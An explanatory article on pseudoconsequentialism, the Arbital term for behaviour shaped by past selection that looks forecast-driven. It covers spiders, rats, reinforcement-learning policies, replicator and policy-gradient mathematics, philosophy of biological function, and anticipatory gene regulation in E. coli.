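# Pseudoconsequentialism: behaviour that looks chosen for its future effects but involves no forecast

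## What pseudoconsequentialism means

Pseudoconsequentialism is behaviour that looks chosen for its future effects, in a system that makes no explicit forecast of them. For example, a spider's web catches flies, but the spider need not foresee this when it builds the web. Natural selection shaped the web-building instinct without any foresight. Spiders whose webs caught prey left more offspring, which inherited the instinct. The term comes from *Consequentialist cognition*, a page on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of mathematics and of AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want. The page contrasts pseudoconsequentialism with consequentialist cognition, which means choosing an action because one forecasts that it will lead to a preferred outcome.

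### Choosing by forecast

Arbital's example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only aim is that there be more paperclips. People who discuss it tend to infer that it would improve its own intelligence if it had the means. This inference assumes that the machine can forecast what will happen if it improves itself and if it does not, that the forecasts show more paperclips if it does, that it ranks outcomes by their number of paperclips, and that it outputs the immediate action it predicts will lead to more. The inference fails if any of these assumptions is false. For example, a machine that ranked futures by their paperclips but could not forecast any of them would have no reason to alter its own code.

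The second assumption is strictly a claim about how the forecasts turn out, though it presupposes an ability to compare them. A summary kept with an archived copy of the Arbital page lists the requirements more generally: predicting or guessing the outcomes of different actions, ranking the outcomes, searching for actions whose predicted outcomes rank high, and outputting those actions. The paperclip example needs no search because it starts with two given options. Usually the options aren't given, and finding a good one is a large part of the work.

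A chess program that searches ahead is a clear example of a consequentialist. It works out the positions that could follow from a possible move and the opponent's replies, scores those positions, and plays the move with the best expected result. It does this only for chess, so a system can be a consequentialist about one subject and nothing else. Humans plan across domains. In Arbital's example, winning a chess game leads to winning a tournament, which brings prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk.

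The same procedure has a simple mathematical form, which Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, set out for readers of his posts on reasoning and AI. Each possible outcome O has a utility U(O), a number for how good it is, and each action A gives each outcome some probability P(O | A). The expected utility of an action is then

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over all outcomes O,

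and the system picks the action for which this sum is largest. His example is a person deciding whether to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. If she survives with probability 0.9 when treated and 0.3 when not, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, and the person gives the penicillin. A bare ranking of outcomes would have been enough here, since with two outcomes the better action is whichever makes the better outcome likelier. With three it would not be enough: a ranking of good, middling and bad cannot settle whether a sure middling result beats an even chance of good or bad. For this reason an agent with uncertain forecasts needs utilities and not merely an order of preference, a refinement that the Arbital page adds in passing.

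The advantage of forecasting is clearest when the facts change. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone has pocketed the car keys to drive to a supermarket for chocolate when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate there. The driver takes the keys back out at once, without having to make the trip and learn from finding the shelf empty, because the value of having the keys depended on a belief about where they would lead.

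Some agents in current AI research work the same way. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent played games by choosing among several candidate actions at each step. One component predicted what the agent would observe after each distinct candidate, a second (a "critic") estimated how good each predicted situation was, and the agent took the action with the highest estimate. With this method it scored 66.4%, 9.5 points above a majority vote and 4 points below the 70.4% it reached when the true consequences replaced the predicted ones. The score fell to 61.7% when an untrained model supplied the predictions, which is good evidence that the choices depended on the forecasts.

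The component that supplies such forecasts is a world model, an internal structure from which a system can work out what would happen if it acted in a given way. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes world models as covering both how the world changes over time and how actions influence what happens. A planner needs the second part, because a system that could predict only what usually comes next could not work out what would happen if it did something else. A world model can still be inaccurate. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) complain in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* that the usual measures assess the clarity of the predicted scene or success in the task, but not whether the model correctly predicts the consequences of alternative actions. A system with a poor world model still chooses by forecast, though it chooses badly.

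### Acting as if by forecast

Arbital defines pseudoconsequentialist systems as those that behave in some ways as if they output actions because those actions lead to particular futures, but "without using an explicit cognitive model and explicit forecasts". The spider's web is one example. It is a product of natural selection, which favours fitness, roughly how well an organism's genes leave copies of themselves. Biologists use the more exact term inclusive fitness, which also counts copies that reach the next generation through relatives. A sister counts half as much as oneself because, as Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains, any variation in one person's genome has a 50% chance of being in the sister's as well.

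Another example is a program that learns to play Pong, the video game in which a paddle returns a ball. The program has a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. When it wins a point, say, it receives a reward, a signal that the learning procedure uses to make the preceding actions more likely in future. This is called reinforcement learning, which Yudkowsky's *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* (2007) describes as repeating policies similar to those that earned rewards before. The program may be unable to predict what would happen if the paddle moved left. It may only be repeating what won last time, which works again because Pong stays the same from game to game.

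A rat that has learned a maze behaves similarly. It repeats the turns that brought it to the food before, and they bring it there again if nobody has moved the walls or the food.

In each of these cases the future outcome seems to cause the present action, which Arbital calls "pseudo-backwards-causation". In fact the causation runs forward, because past outcomes shaped the behaviour, and future outcomes resemble past ones as long as the environment stays the same. The definition requires only that the behaviour look chosen for its future effects and involve no explicit model. It doesn't specify how the behaviour comes to look that way. Yet the spider, the Pong player and the rat all have a history in which behaviour survived or grew stronger because of what it had led to, and it is hard to see what would justify the "as if" without some such history. A reader of Yudkowsky's post on DNA made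 this point with a joke, that a dropped brick obeys the physics of curved spacetime perfectly without a brain, so perhaps bricks should be professors of physics. The brick does fall as the equations predict, but it has no such history, since no one selected it over other bricks because of where they landed.

### The process and what it leaves behind

Arbital calls natural selection a pseudoconsequentialist process. The same definition also fits the products of such processes, including the Pong player's policy and the spider's instinct. Natural selection and reinforcement learning are selection processes, which keep or strengthen variants according to the effects those variants actually had. An instinct or a trained network is a selected product. Selection processes and selected products respond quite differently to a changed world.

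Suppose that the flying insects in a valley die out and only crawling ones remain. A spider whose instinct makes no allowance for this will keep hanging webs in the air until it starves. If spiders in the population vary in how low they build, natural selection will respond, because those that build lower will now leave more offspring. Neither the spider's behaviour nor the change in the population involves a forecast. But selection responds to new effects in every generation, whereas the individual spider's instinct was fixed before it hatched. The response is slow. Yudkowsky's figure is that even a simple beneficial mutation needs hundreds of generations to spread through a whole population.

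During training, the result of each game alters the Pong player's policy. Once the engineers stop training and freeze the policy, even a thousand straight losses would not change how it plays the next game. Whether "the Pong player" responds to new effects therefore depends on whether the speaker means the learning system or the finished policy.

The rat is more complicated because it is still learning. Past rewards produced its present route through the maze, but a few unrewarded runs may change that route. Natural selection produced the rat's capacity to learn, so two selection processes shape its behaviour, and learning is much faster than natural selection.

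A pseudoconsequentialist process can produce a genuine consequentialist. Arbital gives humans as an example, since natural selection has no model of anything but humans make explicit plans. Conversely, an air conditioner forecasts nothing, but its engineers chose the design because they predicted that it would produce cold air. Knowing that reinforcement learning produced an AI system is therefore not enough to determine whether the system itself makes forecasts.

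The distinction matters most under distribution shift, when a system acts in situations that differ from those in which it was selected. Without such a shift, a product of selection and a planner with the same goal may behave identically. Arbital's example is birth control, which cut the link between sex and reproduction, while human DNA still reflects the old environment in which that link held. Distribution shift can affect a planner too, since its world model may have been learned in circumstances that no longer hold. But a planner can change course when it learns that circumstances have changed, as the driver with the car keys did.

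### The history of the word

In moral philosophy, consequentialism is instead a family of theories on which the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. G. E. M. Anscombe coined the word in 1958, though she used it in a different sense from today's. Utilitarianism, which tells people to bring about the greatest overall well-being, is probably the best-known of these theories. The ethical sense is connected to the cognitive one because anyone who tries to follow such a theory has to predict what their actions will do, as *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) observes. But reasoning as a consequentialist in the cognitive sense doesn't require holding any of these theories. A burglar who watches a house to learn when the owners go out reasons this way, whatever he thinks about morality.

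The cognitive sense seems to go back to Yudkowsky's posts of November 2007. One of them, *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, equates "consequentialist reasoning" with "backward chaining from goal to action", which means starting from the desired result and working back to a first step. Its example is an experiment with chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky credits to Döhl (1970). Food is locked in a transparent box, the key to that box is in another transparent box, and so on through five boxes. A second series of five boxes leads to no food. The chimpanzee has to choose between two keys at the start, and can learn to choose correctly. Yudkowsky added that he knew of no non-primate species that could do this. A commenter replied, without citing a study, that cetaceans, corvids and octopuses can.

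These posts already contain the idea behind the later prefix, but they use the terms loosely. *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* uses "consequentialism" without qualification in its title. The follow-up, *Thou Art Godshatter*, allows that natural selection "sort-of reasons consequentially, but only by depending on the actual consequences", but a few paragraphs later it drops the "sort-of" and refers to "consequentialist reasoning by DNA". *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, from the 15th, uses "a consequentialist" as a noun for a kind of decision-maker. The "pseudo" on Arbital makes the same qualification as the earlier "sort-of", but more consistently.

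Yudkowsky probably wrote the Arbital page too, though its public copies show neither an author nor a date. *By Likes*, an index of Arbital, credits him with the parent page, "Advanced agent properties", and the vocabulary is plainly his.

The parent word, "consequentialist", spread through discussions of AI alignment and caused some confusion. In 2021 the Effective Altruism Forum carried a transcript of a dialogue between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and one reader asked in the comments what the word meant. The reply said that Yudkowsky had probably coined the term, by analogy between a theory on which people *should* base actions on their consequences and a kind of reasoning in which they *do*. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky said that his usual terms had confused people, and he spoke instead of searching for inputs whose results get a high score. This wording may avoid the ethical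 associations, but read literally, it does not require the searcher to predict the results. A process that tries things out and keeps what scores well satisfies it just as a chess program does, so the wording does not make the distinction that "pseudoconsequentialist" was meant to mark.

The word "pseudoconsequentialist" seems to appear almost nowhere except in copies of the Arbital page. It is best taken as that website's convenient label, not an established technical term.

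## How past effects can stand in for a forecast

A hungry rat explores a box, and one of its movements happens to press a lever that releases food. After this has happened several times, the rat goes to the lever as soon as it enters the box. An observer would say that it presses the lever to get food. Suppose, though, that the rat learns in the simplest possible way: food strengthens whatever movement came just before it, and the rat retains nothing about what the lever does. (Whether real rats learn like this is a question for experiment.) The observer's description will still fit the rat's behaviour, and a short argument explains why:

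1. The rat's movements differed in their effects. Pressing the lever brought food, and sniffing at the corners did not.
2. The movements that brought food became more frequent because they had brought it.
3. A press on the lever still releases food.
4. Therefore the rat presses the lever now because earlier presses brought food, and this press will bring food too.

The argument applies equally to the spider's web, except that natural selection does the strengthening and takes many generations over it.

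The act occurs because of its past effects, and it succeeds because the environment has stayed the same. If an experimenter disconnects the lever overnight, the rat will press it the next morning for the same reason as before, but it will get nothing.

The "because" in the second step is essential. If the rat happens to flick its tail whenever it presses the lever, food will strengthen the flick too, but it would be wrong to say that the rat flicks its tail to get food. An effect also has to occur before it can strengthen anything, so past pellets can't prepare the rat for the first time the lever delivers a shock.

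The psychologist B. F. Skinner gave the best-known statement of this view in *Selection by Consequences* (1981), which describes a single kind of causation that operates at three levels. Natural selection shapes species. Operant conditioning, the strengthening of behaviour by events that follow it, shapes the individual. Cultures evolve because practices that help a group solve its problems last as long as the group does. Only operant conditioning is fast enough to watch, and Skinner compared it to a hundred million years of natural selection compressed into a very short period.

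The levels can also work together. Ducklings have an innate tendency to move towards large moving objects, and being close to such an object also reinforces whatever movement brought them there. Both processes keep the duckling near its mother. Selection within a lifetime does not require a brain. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the immune system as the prime example of learning outside the nervous system. Immune cells carry different receptors, and the cells whose receptors happen to fit an invader multiply.

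### Why the future seems to cause the act

The rat presses the lever before the food arrives, so the food cannot have caused the press. Yet "the rat presses the lever because that brings food" sounds true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, the biologist Ernst Mayr listed this apparent backward causation as one of four reasons why talk of purposes remains controversial in biology.

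Saying that a rat presses a lever for food seems to put the cause after its effect, because "food" covers both the pellets the rat ate yesterday and the one it is about to eat. Yesterday's pellets caused today's press. If the lever is disconnected, the rat still presses it although no pellet follows, so a coming pellet cannot be what causes the press.

*Functional Analysis and Etiology* reports a related objection from the philosopher Robert Cummins, who held that what a heart does is causally irrelevant to its presence, since a heart cannot pump until it is there. This is true of any particular heart, but earlier hearts pumped and so kept alive the animals from which present animals inherited the genes for building hearts. Skinner similarly argues that a species has eyes because certain earlier members saw better than others and were more likely to pass the variation on. The present effects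 of learned behaviour are not what it is for, and are "merely similar to the consequences which have shaped and maintained it".

Skinner rejected the idea that an organism stores information about past rewards and consults it. He argued that past rewards change the organism, and that it behaves differently because it has changed. This fits the simplest kind of learner, in which the only trace of yesterday's food is a stronger tendency to press the lever. It is less convincing as a general claim, because some reinforcement learning programs store an estimate of how good each action has been (a cached value), though they keep no record of what made it good.

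Planning involves no backward causation either. When someone drives to a supermarket for chocolate, the forecast of chocolate exists before the drive and helps to cause it. In the rat, the strengthening left by earlier pellets helps to cause the behaviour in place of a forecast.

Whether to describe this as purposeful is partly a choice of words. *Adaptation, Teleology, and Selection by Consequences* (1993) reserves the term "teleological" for processes that involve a mind or a vital force, and classes reinforcement and natural selection as neither teleological nor mechanistic. The philosopher Larry Wright took a more permissive view.

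### Wright's account of function

*Functions* (Godfrey-Smith 1993) reviews twenty years of debate that began with Wright's 1973 article of the same title. On Wright's account, the function of X is Z if "X is there because it does Z" and Z is a result of X's being there. The function of the rat's lever-pressing is to bring food, and the function of the spider's web is to catch flies. Neither claim requires a forecast. Arbital calls it "a fair approximation" to say that spiders weave webs because the webs will catch prey. Changing "will catch" to "catch" makes the statement exactly true on Wright's account.

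The account separates functions from lucky benefits. Godfrey-Smith illustrates the difference with an example from the biologist Richard Levins. Heat speeds up the development of many invertebrates and leaves the adults smaller. Being large helps a fruit fly avoid drying out in dry air. In one Middle Eastern population the cool places are also the dry ones, so the flies grow large just where they need to, as if they had adjusted their size to the humidity. Around Puerto Rico the warm places are the dry ones, and the same metabolism makes the flies small where they need to be large. Godfrey-Smith denies that the metabolism has the function of adjusting the fly's size, because it is an unavoidable result of how the fly's body works and does not exist because of this benefit. The second step of the argument about the rat is therefore false of the Middle Eastern flies, even though their size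 looks well planned.

A standard objection is that Wright's formula covers too much. In a case Godfrey-Smith adapted from examples by Christopher Boorse, a small rock holds up a larger one in a fast stream. The water would carry the small rock away if it were not holding up the larger one. So the small rock is there because it holds up the larger one, and by Wright's formula, holding up the larger rock is its function, which seems absurd.

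Ruth Millikan's 1984 account avoids the problem by restricting functions to things in a line of copies. Roughly, a heart's function is whatever past hearts did that explains, through selection, why present hearts exist. The small rock is not a copy of earlier rocks, so it has no function.

A drawback of this reply, as Godfrey-Smith points out, is that it excludes much of what individuals learn. In Fred Dretske's theory of the mind, for example, learning may recruit an inner state to control a movement because the state indicates some outside condition. That fits Wright's formula well, but the inner state is not a descendant of earlier states that did the same. Nor is the rat's lever press on Tuesday the offspring of Monday's. Skinner noticed this too, and wrote that reinforced behaviour is "transmitted" only in the sense that it remains in the individual's repertoire.

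For pseudoconsequentialism, it is probably enough that selection among alternatives makes the same kind of act happen again on later occasions. The rat could do many things when it next enters the box, and the food it got from pressing the lever before explains why it presses it again. The rock doesn't qualify, because it only stays where it is. This requirement is weaker and vaguer than Millikan's, but it includes both the spider and the rat.

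Philosophers also disagree over which period counts. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed in 1987 that a trait's functions depend on its present tendency to succeed under selection, whatever its history. Godfrey-Smith prefers to look at past selection, but only recent selection, because what first established a trait may differ from what has maintained it since. The two views give different answers when the environment changes. In a valley that has just lost its flying insects, webs no longer have any tendency to succeed, but the spiders still build them. Of the two, only past selection can explain this, so the backward-looking view is needed here.

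### The mathematics of selection

The argument about the rat has an exact counterpart in the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe a population of competing variants. Let variant i make up a share p_i of the population and have fitness f_i, the average rate at which its members leave copies of themselves. Then

dp_i/dt = p_i × (f_i − f̄), where f̄ = Σ p_j × f_j is the average fitness of the population.

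When a variant does better than average, its share grows in proportion to both its lead over the average and its current size. Even a much better variant grows slowly while it is rare, because it has few members to copy.

George Price's equation, which dates from 1970, is more general. It gives the change in the average of any measurable trait z from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w_i, z_i) / w̄ + E(w_i × Δz_i) / w̄.

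Here w_i is the number of offspring that individual i has, w̄ is the average number, and Δz_i is the difference in the trait between individual i and its offspring. The first term is the effect of selection. Its covariance, Cov(w_i, z_i), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The second term is the effect of imperfect copying.

The replicator equation follows if copying is perfect. Let z be 1 for individuals that carry variant A and 0 for the rest, so that the average of z is A's share, p. The covariance is then p × w_A − p × w̄, and the selection term becomes

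Δp = p × (w_A − w̄) / w̄,

which is the replicator equation for separate generations.

Imperfect copying can cancel the effect of selection. Farzulla (2026), in *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, gives the extreme case of two types that both produce 1% offspring of the first type and 99% of the second. The population settles at those proportions however much fitter the first type is. Saying that selection "kept" a variant therefore has to mean that later copies resemble earlier ones.

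The covariance also does not show whether a trait causes success. A trait that contributes nothing, like the rat's tail flick, covaries positively with success if it accompanies one that does contribute. So a positive selection term shows that a trait spread, but not that it has a function in Wright's sense.

Reinforcement learning leads to nearly the same equation. Consider a program that faces a single situation and chooses among several actions. It stores a number y_a for each action a, its preference for that action, and converts the preferences into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

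π(a) = exp(y_a) / Σ exp(y_b), summed over all actions b.

If action a brings an average reward q(a), the program's overall average is v = Σ π(a) × q(a). The policy gradient method changes each preference in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise v. Differentiating gives the change

Δy_a = η × π(a) × (q(a) − v),

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

This closely resembles the replicator equation, with probabilities in place of shares and average rewards in place of fitness. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) note this in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that such a learner can count as an evolving population of simpler agents, each of which always plays one action. Drawing a random agent from that population is the same as drawing an action from the policy. But the comparison is loose, as they partly acknowledge, because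 the right-hand side here changes the preferences, while in the replicator equation it changes the shares themselves.

To compare like with like, one has to work out what happens to the probabilities. Under the softmax, any change in preferences changes them by

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) × (dy_a/dt − Σ π(b) × dy_b/dt).

Putting in the policy gradient gives the result that Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, use:

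dπ(a)/dt = π(a) × [π(a) × (q(a) − v) − Σ π(b)² × (q(b) − v)].

This has an extra factor of probability, which slows the recovery of rare actions. With two actions and equal step sizes, the change is 2 × π × (1 − π) times as fast as in the replicator equation, where π is the probability of either action. That is half the speed when the actions are equally likely, 18% when one has a probability of 10%, and about 2% when its probability is 1%.

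The natural policy gradient removes the extra factor. The ordinary gradient judges the size of a step by how far the preferences move, and the natural gradient judges it by how far the probabilities move. For this purpose it uses a table of numbers called the Fisher information matrix, which for the softmax is F = diag(π) − ππᵀ. Multiplying F by the list of average rewards gives π(a) × q(a) − π(a) × v for each action a, which is exactly the ordinary gradient. The natural gradient undoes the multiplication by F and leaves q(a), apart from a constant that is the same for every action and has no effect on the probabilities. Taking this constant to be −v gives

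dy_a/dt = q(a) − v.

The average of q(b) − v over the policy is zero, so the formula for the probabilities reduces to

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) × (q(a) − v),

which is the replicator equation.

None of this requires a forecast. The program does not know q(a) in advance. In the simplest version it tries an action a, receives a reward r, and changes its preference for each action b by

Δy_b = η × (r − r̄) × (1[b = a] − π(b)),

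where r̄ is the average of its earlier rewards, and 1[b = a] is 1 for the action it tried and 0 for the others. On average over the program's random choices, this equals the ordinary policy gradient step. Apart from the step size and the current probabilities, its terms are a reward that the program has received and an average of such rewards. In longer tasks r becomes the return, the sum of the rewards that followed the action, so delayed effects can count too, but only after they have happened. Fitness in a population is likewise a matter of offspring already born. The expected utility formula contains P(O | A), the probability of an outcome given an action, and none of these equations has a term of that kind.

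The match with the replicator equation is exact only in simple cases. Hennes and colleagues prove it for a single situation in which the program stores a separate preference for each action and learns the reward of every action at each step. A deep network uses the same weights in many situations, so strengthening an action in one situation can alter behaviour in others. For networks, Hennes and colleagues propose applying the natural gradient only at the output and the ordinary gradient to the weights that produce the output.

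Q-learning departs from the equation in another way. It stores an estimate Q(a) of each action's return and moves the estimate towards the returns it observes. If the program always takes the action with the highest estimate, there is no gradual growth. An action has probability zero until its estimate overtakes the others, and then it has probability one. If the program instead applies the softmax to Q(a)/τ, where τ is a positive number that controls how random its choices are, and updates all its estimates equally often at rate α, then in a single situation

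dπ(a)/dt = α × π(a) × [(q(a) − v)/τ − (ln π(a) − Σ π(b) × ln π(b))].

The first part inside the brackets is the replicator equation again. The second pushes the probabilities back towards equality. In tasks with several steps, Q-learning also uses its own estimate for the next situation in place of returns it hasn't received yet. Not every term is therefore a reward, although earlier rewards produced the estimates. The argument about the rat thus applies beyond the replicator equation, because it requires only that what worked before become more likely, no matter how quickly.

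### Two variants and a reversal

In a simple example, variant A makes up 10% of a population and leaves 1.2 offspring for every one left by its only rival, B. Average fitness is 1.02, so after one generation A's share rises to 0.1 × 1.2 / 1.02, or about 11.8%, without any planning.

The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.2 in every generation. It starts at 1 to 9 and must exceed 9 to 1 for A to pass 90%, which is an 81-fold rise. 1.2 to the 24th power is about 79.5 and to the 25th about 95.4, so A passes 90% in the 25th generation. The population then looks as if someone had chosen A for its higher fitness.

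Suppose that the two variants swap fitnesses when A stands at 90%. The ratio of A to the other variant, which starts at 9 to 1, then shrinks by a factor of 1.2 every generation. A still has a majority of 50.2% after 12 generations, but falls to 45.7% in the thirteenth. The average fitness drops from 1.18 to 1.02 at the swap and takes 25 generations to recover. An observer who arrived during the first 12 generations, and assumed that the population preferred its majority variant, would conclude that it preferred lower fitness.

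A planner with a correct model would compare 1.0 for A with 1.2 for B and switch to B at its next opportunity. If it could foresee the swap, it would be ready beforehand. A planner whose model still gave A the higher fitness would keep choosing A, and would do so forever if it never checked its model against results. The population doesn't need a correct model, because the actual numbers of offspring drive the change. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern argues that, in general, evolutionary methods are worse at planning in the short run but operate on real outcomes, so they can act as a check on faster methods that may be mistaken.

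Past success also makes the response slower. If A has reached 99% when the fitnesses swap, it keeps its majority until the 26th generation, or until the 38th if it has reached 99.9%. If B has died out, A keeps its majority forever.

### When the resemblance holds

Some products of selection, such as a frozen policy or an individual spider's instinct, no longer change. Their behaviour continues to look chosen for its effects only while two conditions hold.

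The act must still lead to the effect. This is the third step of the argument about the rat, and it is false if an experimenter has disconnected the lever. Skinner makes the general point about innate behaviour, which he says worked well only in conditions fairly similar to those in which selection had produced it. The conditions need to be similar only in the link between act and effect. Repainting the box makes no difference if the lever still works and the rat still recognises it.

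The cues that trigger the act must also still indicate the right situation. They can stop doing so even if the act keeps its usual effect. Selection favoured ducklings that followed large moving objects because following brought them closer to the object, and the object was usually their mother. A duckling that follows a dog still gets closer to it, but being close to a dog offers no protection.

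When either of these fails, the resemblance can return only through further selection, which has three requirements of its own.

Past effects can stand in for a forecast only while feedback continues and still depends on those effects. A program that receives no more rewards stays as it is. A subtler failure occurs when rewards continue but no longer depend on the effect that once made them useful. Skinner observes that food became reinforcing through natural selection, yet people learn to eat foods that are bad for them. Their learning works normally, but the feedback now depends on taste, so they look like people who choose food for its taste rather than for their health.

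Past effects can stand in for a forecast only if the environment changes more slowly than selection can respond. In the example of the two variants, B needed 13 generations after the swap to gain a majority. If the fitnesses had changed back after five, B would have reached only about 22% before declining again, and A would have kept its majority the whole time it was the worse variant. If conditions shift steadily, a population may follow the best variant without ever reaching it.

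How slow is slow enough depends on the learning rule, and two rules that both lack foresight can differ greatly. Hennes and colleagues tested this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The learner won a point if the coins matched and lost a point if they differed. Its opponent showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, so always playing tails would have won an average of 0.2 points per round, the best result for any fixed choice. A rule called Hedge, which in this setting is equivalent to the replicator equation, fell short of the total for always playing tails by a roughly constant amount, however long the game lasted. With the ordinary policy gradient, the shortfall grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When the experimenters added a third action that always lost, the policy gradient's shortfall grew in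 direct proportion to the number of rounds, even with the step size tuned for each length of game.

The extra factor of probability explains the difference. By the time the opponent switched, the ordinary learner was very unlikely to choose tails, and its rule increases the preference for an unlikely action only slowly. Further tests used neural networks as players in two small poker games and a bidding game, with the rewards reversed every 330,000 learning steps. The modified rule adapted faster than the ordinary policy gradient in all three games. A selection process with a good updating rule may therefore keep up with the changes it actually meets, so a planner's speed in responding to a change is not the right standard for every question about these systems.

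Finally, a better variant must be available. According to Skinner, some species have stayed the same for millions of years because either no new variations appeared or the prevailing conditions did not select those that did. Selection can only act on variants that already exist, so a population made up entirely of variant A cannot respond to a change that favours B, no matter how strongly. A planner, by contrast, may be able to work out a course of action that nobody has tried.

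Imperfect copying can supply the missing variants. Suppose one in every hundred offspring, whichever variant the parent carries, has the other variant. While A is the fitter variant, it settles at about 94% of the population. After a swap, it loses its majority in the thirteenth generation, whether the earlier conditions lasted for a hundred generations or a million. The drawback is that about 6% of the population always carries the worse variant. More copying errors would raise that share, and as Farzulla's equations show, if offspring were equally likely to be of either type whatever their parents were, selection would have no lasting effect on the shares of the two variants.

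## Natural selection as a designer without foresight

A squirrel that eats a nut in autumn is more likely to have offspring months later. In Yudkowsky's account, the squirrel digests the nut, burns some of the calories and turns the rest into fat, which keeps it alive through the winter. It then mates, one of its sperm fertilises an egg, and the female gives birth to young that carry half its genes. No squirrel could work this out, and Yudkowsky thinks that no animal except a human can connect eating with reproduction. Squirrels eat nuts anyway, because earlier squirrels that ate well left more offspring than those that didn't.

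The length of this chain did not hinder selection, because every step actually happened, in millions of squirrels. Selection would have worked just as well through a chain twice as long if it had led to as many extra offspring, but the longer chain would have been much harder for a brain to imagine.

Natural selection can't build the location of a particular nut tree into a squirrel's genes, because the tree will die long before that could happen. But selection could produce a brain that learns locations, and a reward for calories that leads the squirrel to prefer foods whose taste has come with calories before. The squirrel learns which tastes go with calories, but it never learns that calories lead to offspring, since that link is already built into what it finds rewarding. Yudkowsky says birds don't learn to fly by noticing which wing movements lead to more eggs, because that feedback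 would take too long. They learn from whether they lurch in the air, which they can feel at once.

### Bacteria that prepare in advance

Selection can even produce organisms that prepare for future events. When *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium with no nerve cells, enters a mammal's mouth, the temperature around it rises to 37 °C. As it moves into the gut, the oxygen runs low. Mitchell (2009), in *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning*, credits Tagkopoulos and colleagues with discovering that the bacterium links the two changes.

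In experiments published in 2008, they changed either the temperature or the oxygen supply and measured gene activity across the whole genome. Warming the bacteria from 25 °C to 37 °C had a similar effect on gene activity to removing oxygen. The correlation between the two responses was 0.39, compared with 0.11 for osmotic stress and −0.06 for ultraviolet light. The warmed bacteria turned down the genes they use for breathing oxygen, although oxygen was still plentiful. This makes sense if warmth usually comes just before a shortage of oxygen, but would be a mistake if warmth were unrelated to the oxygen supply.

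The two responses might instead be linked because the cell's chemistry makes the link unavoidable. To test this, the researchers raised bacteria in conditions where the usual cue was wrong, with oxygen rising 40 minutes after each warming and falling 40 minutes after each cooling. In fewer than a hundred generations, the population's growth rate in the warm, oxygen-rich phase increased by more than half. The correlation between the responses was 0.53 in the original strain and 0.19 in the evolved one 16 minutes after warming, and 0.39 and 0.06 at 44 minutes. The link is therefore not chemically unavoidable. The researchers conceded that some regularity in the wild other than the trip into the gut might have produced it.

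In Mitchell's own example, *E. coli* meets lactose early in its passage through the gut and maltose about three hours later. The bacteria prepare only for the later sugar. He found that lactose switches on the genes for digesting maltose to about 37% of full activity on average, but maltose has no effect on the genes for digesting lactose.

To see whether this helps the bacteria, he grew some cultures with lactose for three hours and others without it, then moved them all to maltose. The cultures given lactose grew better, though only by a few per cent (p = 0.02). Cultures that received the sugars in the reverse order gained nothing, and neither galactose nor sucrose worked in place of lactose. *Biological Prescience*, a review of anticipation in living things, notes that he did not directly measure how much sooner the bacteria could digest maltose.

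Mitchell also tested three populations that had spent 500 generations with plenty of lactose and no maltose. They could still live on maltose, but lactose now activated their maltose genes much less. This suggests that preparing for maltose is a disadvantage when the maltose never comes, and that selection then removes it.

Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, add a similar case in yeast and suggest that anticipation may be ubiquitous in biology. That seems premature, because more than a decade later *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* still counted only two earlier studies that had reported it in *E. coli*. Mitchell also tried to evolve a new anticipatory link by giving bacteria maltose and then a heat shock, daily for three months. They became more resistant to heat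 but never evolved to prepare for it on sensing maltose. Others have since had more success. Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*, report that anticipation evolved in about 850 generations of alternating exposure to the sugar rhamnose and the poison paraquat. López García de Lomana and Baliga, in *New Study on How Microbes Learn to Predict the Future*, describe yeast that evolved to prepare for a toxin on sensing caffeine.

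A bacterium that turns down its oxygen genes when it gets warm is like the rat at the disconnected lever, although Tagkopoulos and colleagues say their bacteria have an "internal model" of the environment. When the experimenters reversed the order, individual bacteria kept preparing for the wrong event until better-suited variants replaced them.

### What selection cannot do

Making enzymes for maltose before there is any maltose uses energy now and brings a benefit hours later. So selection can produce organisms that accept a loss for a later gain, provided that the gain has followed the loss many times before. Bacteria that used this energy on earlier trips through the gut also received the benefit, and today's bacteria inherited the behaviour from them. But if a variant does worse now, its usefulness in conditions that have not yet occurred can't make selection favour it.

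Suppose that mutations A and B each reduce the number of offspring by 1% when they occur alone, but increase it by 10% when they occur together. An engineer who understood this would make both changes at once. Under natural selection, the ratio of carriers of A alone to non-carriers falls by 1% each generation, reaching 37% of its original value after 100 generations. The beneficial combination can arise only if B occurs in one of the remaining carriers, or if both mutations occur at once. In a small population, A may also persist by chance for longer than selection alone would allow.

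Tagkopoulos and colleagues saw a population get stuck in this way in a computer simulation. Simulated cells gained energy by switching on a response when food was available, but the response itself used energy. Food arrived shortly after either of two signals, but not when both came together. A fairly successful but unstable type of cell evolved, then disappeared, and the population settled on an inferior type for about 800 time periods, until an accidental gene duplication allowed a better one to evolve. *Thou Art Godshatter* gives the retina as a real example of a design that no human engineer would have chosen. In vertebrates it is built backwards, with the nerve fibres in front of the cells that detect light. Turning it round would probably require many generations of worse eyes.

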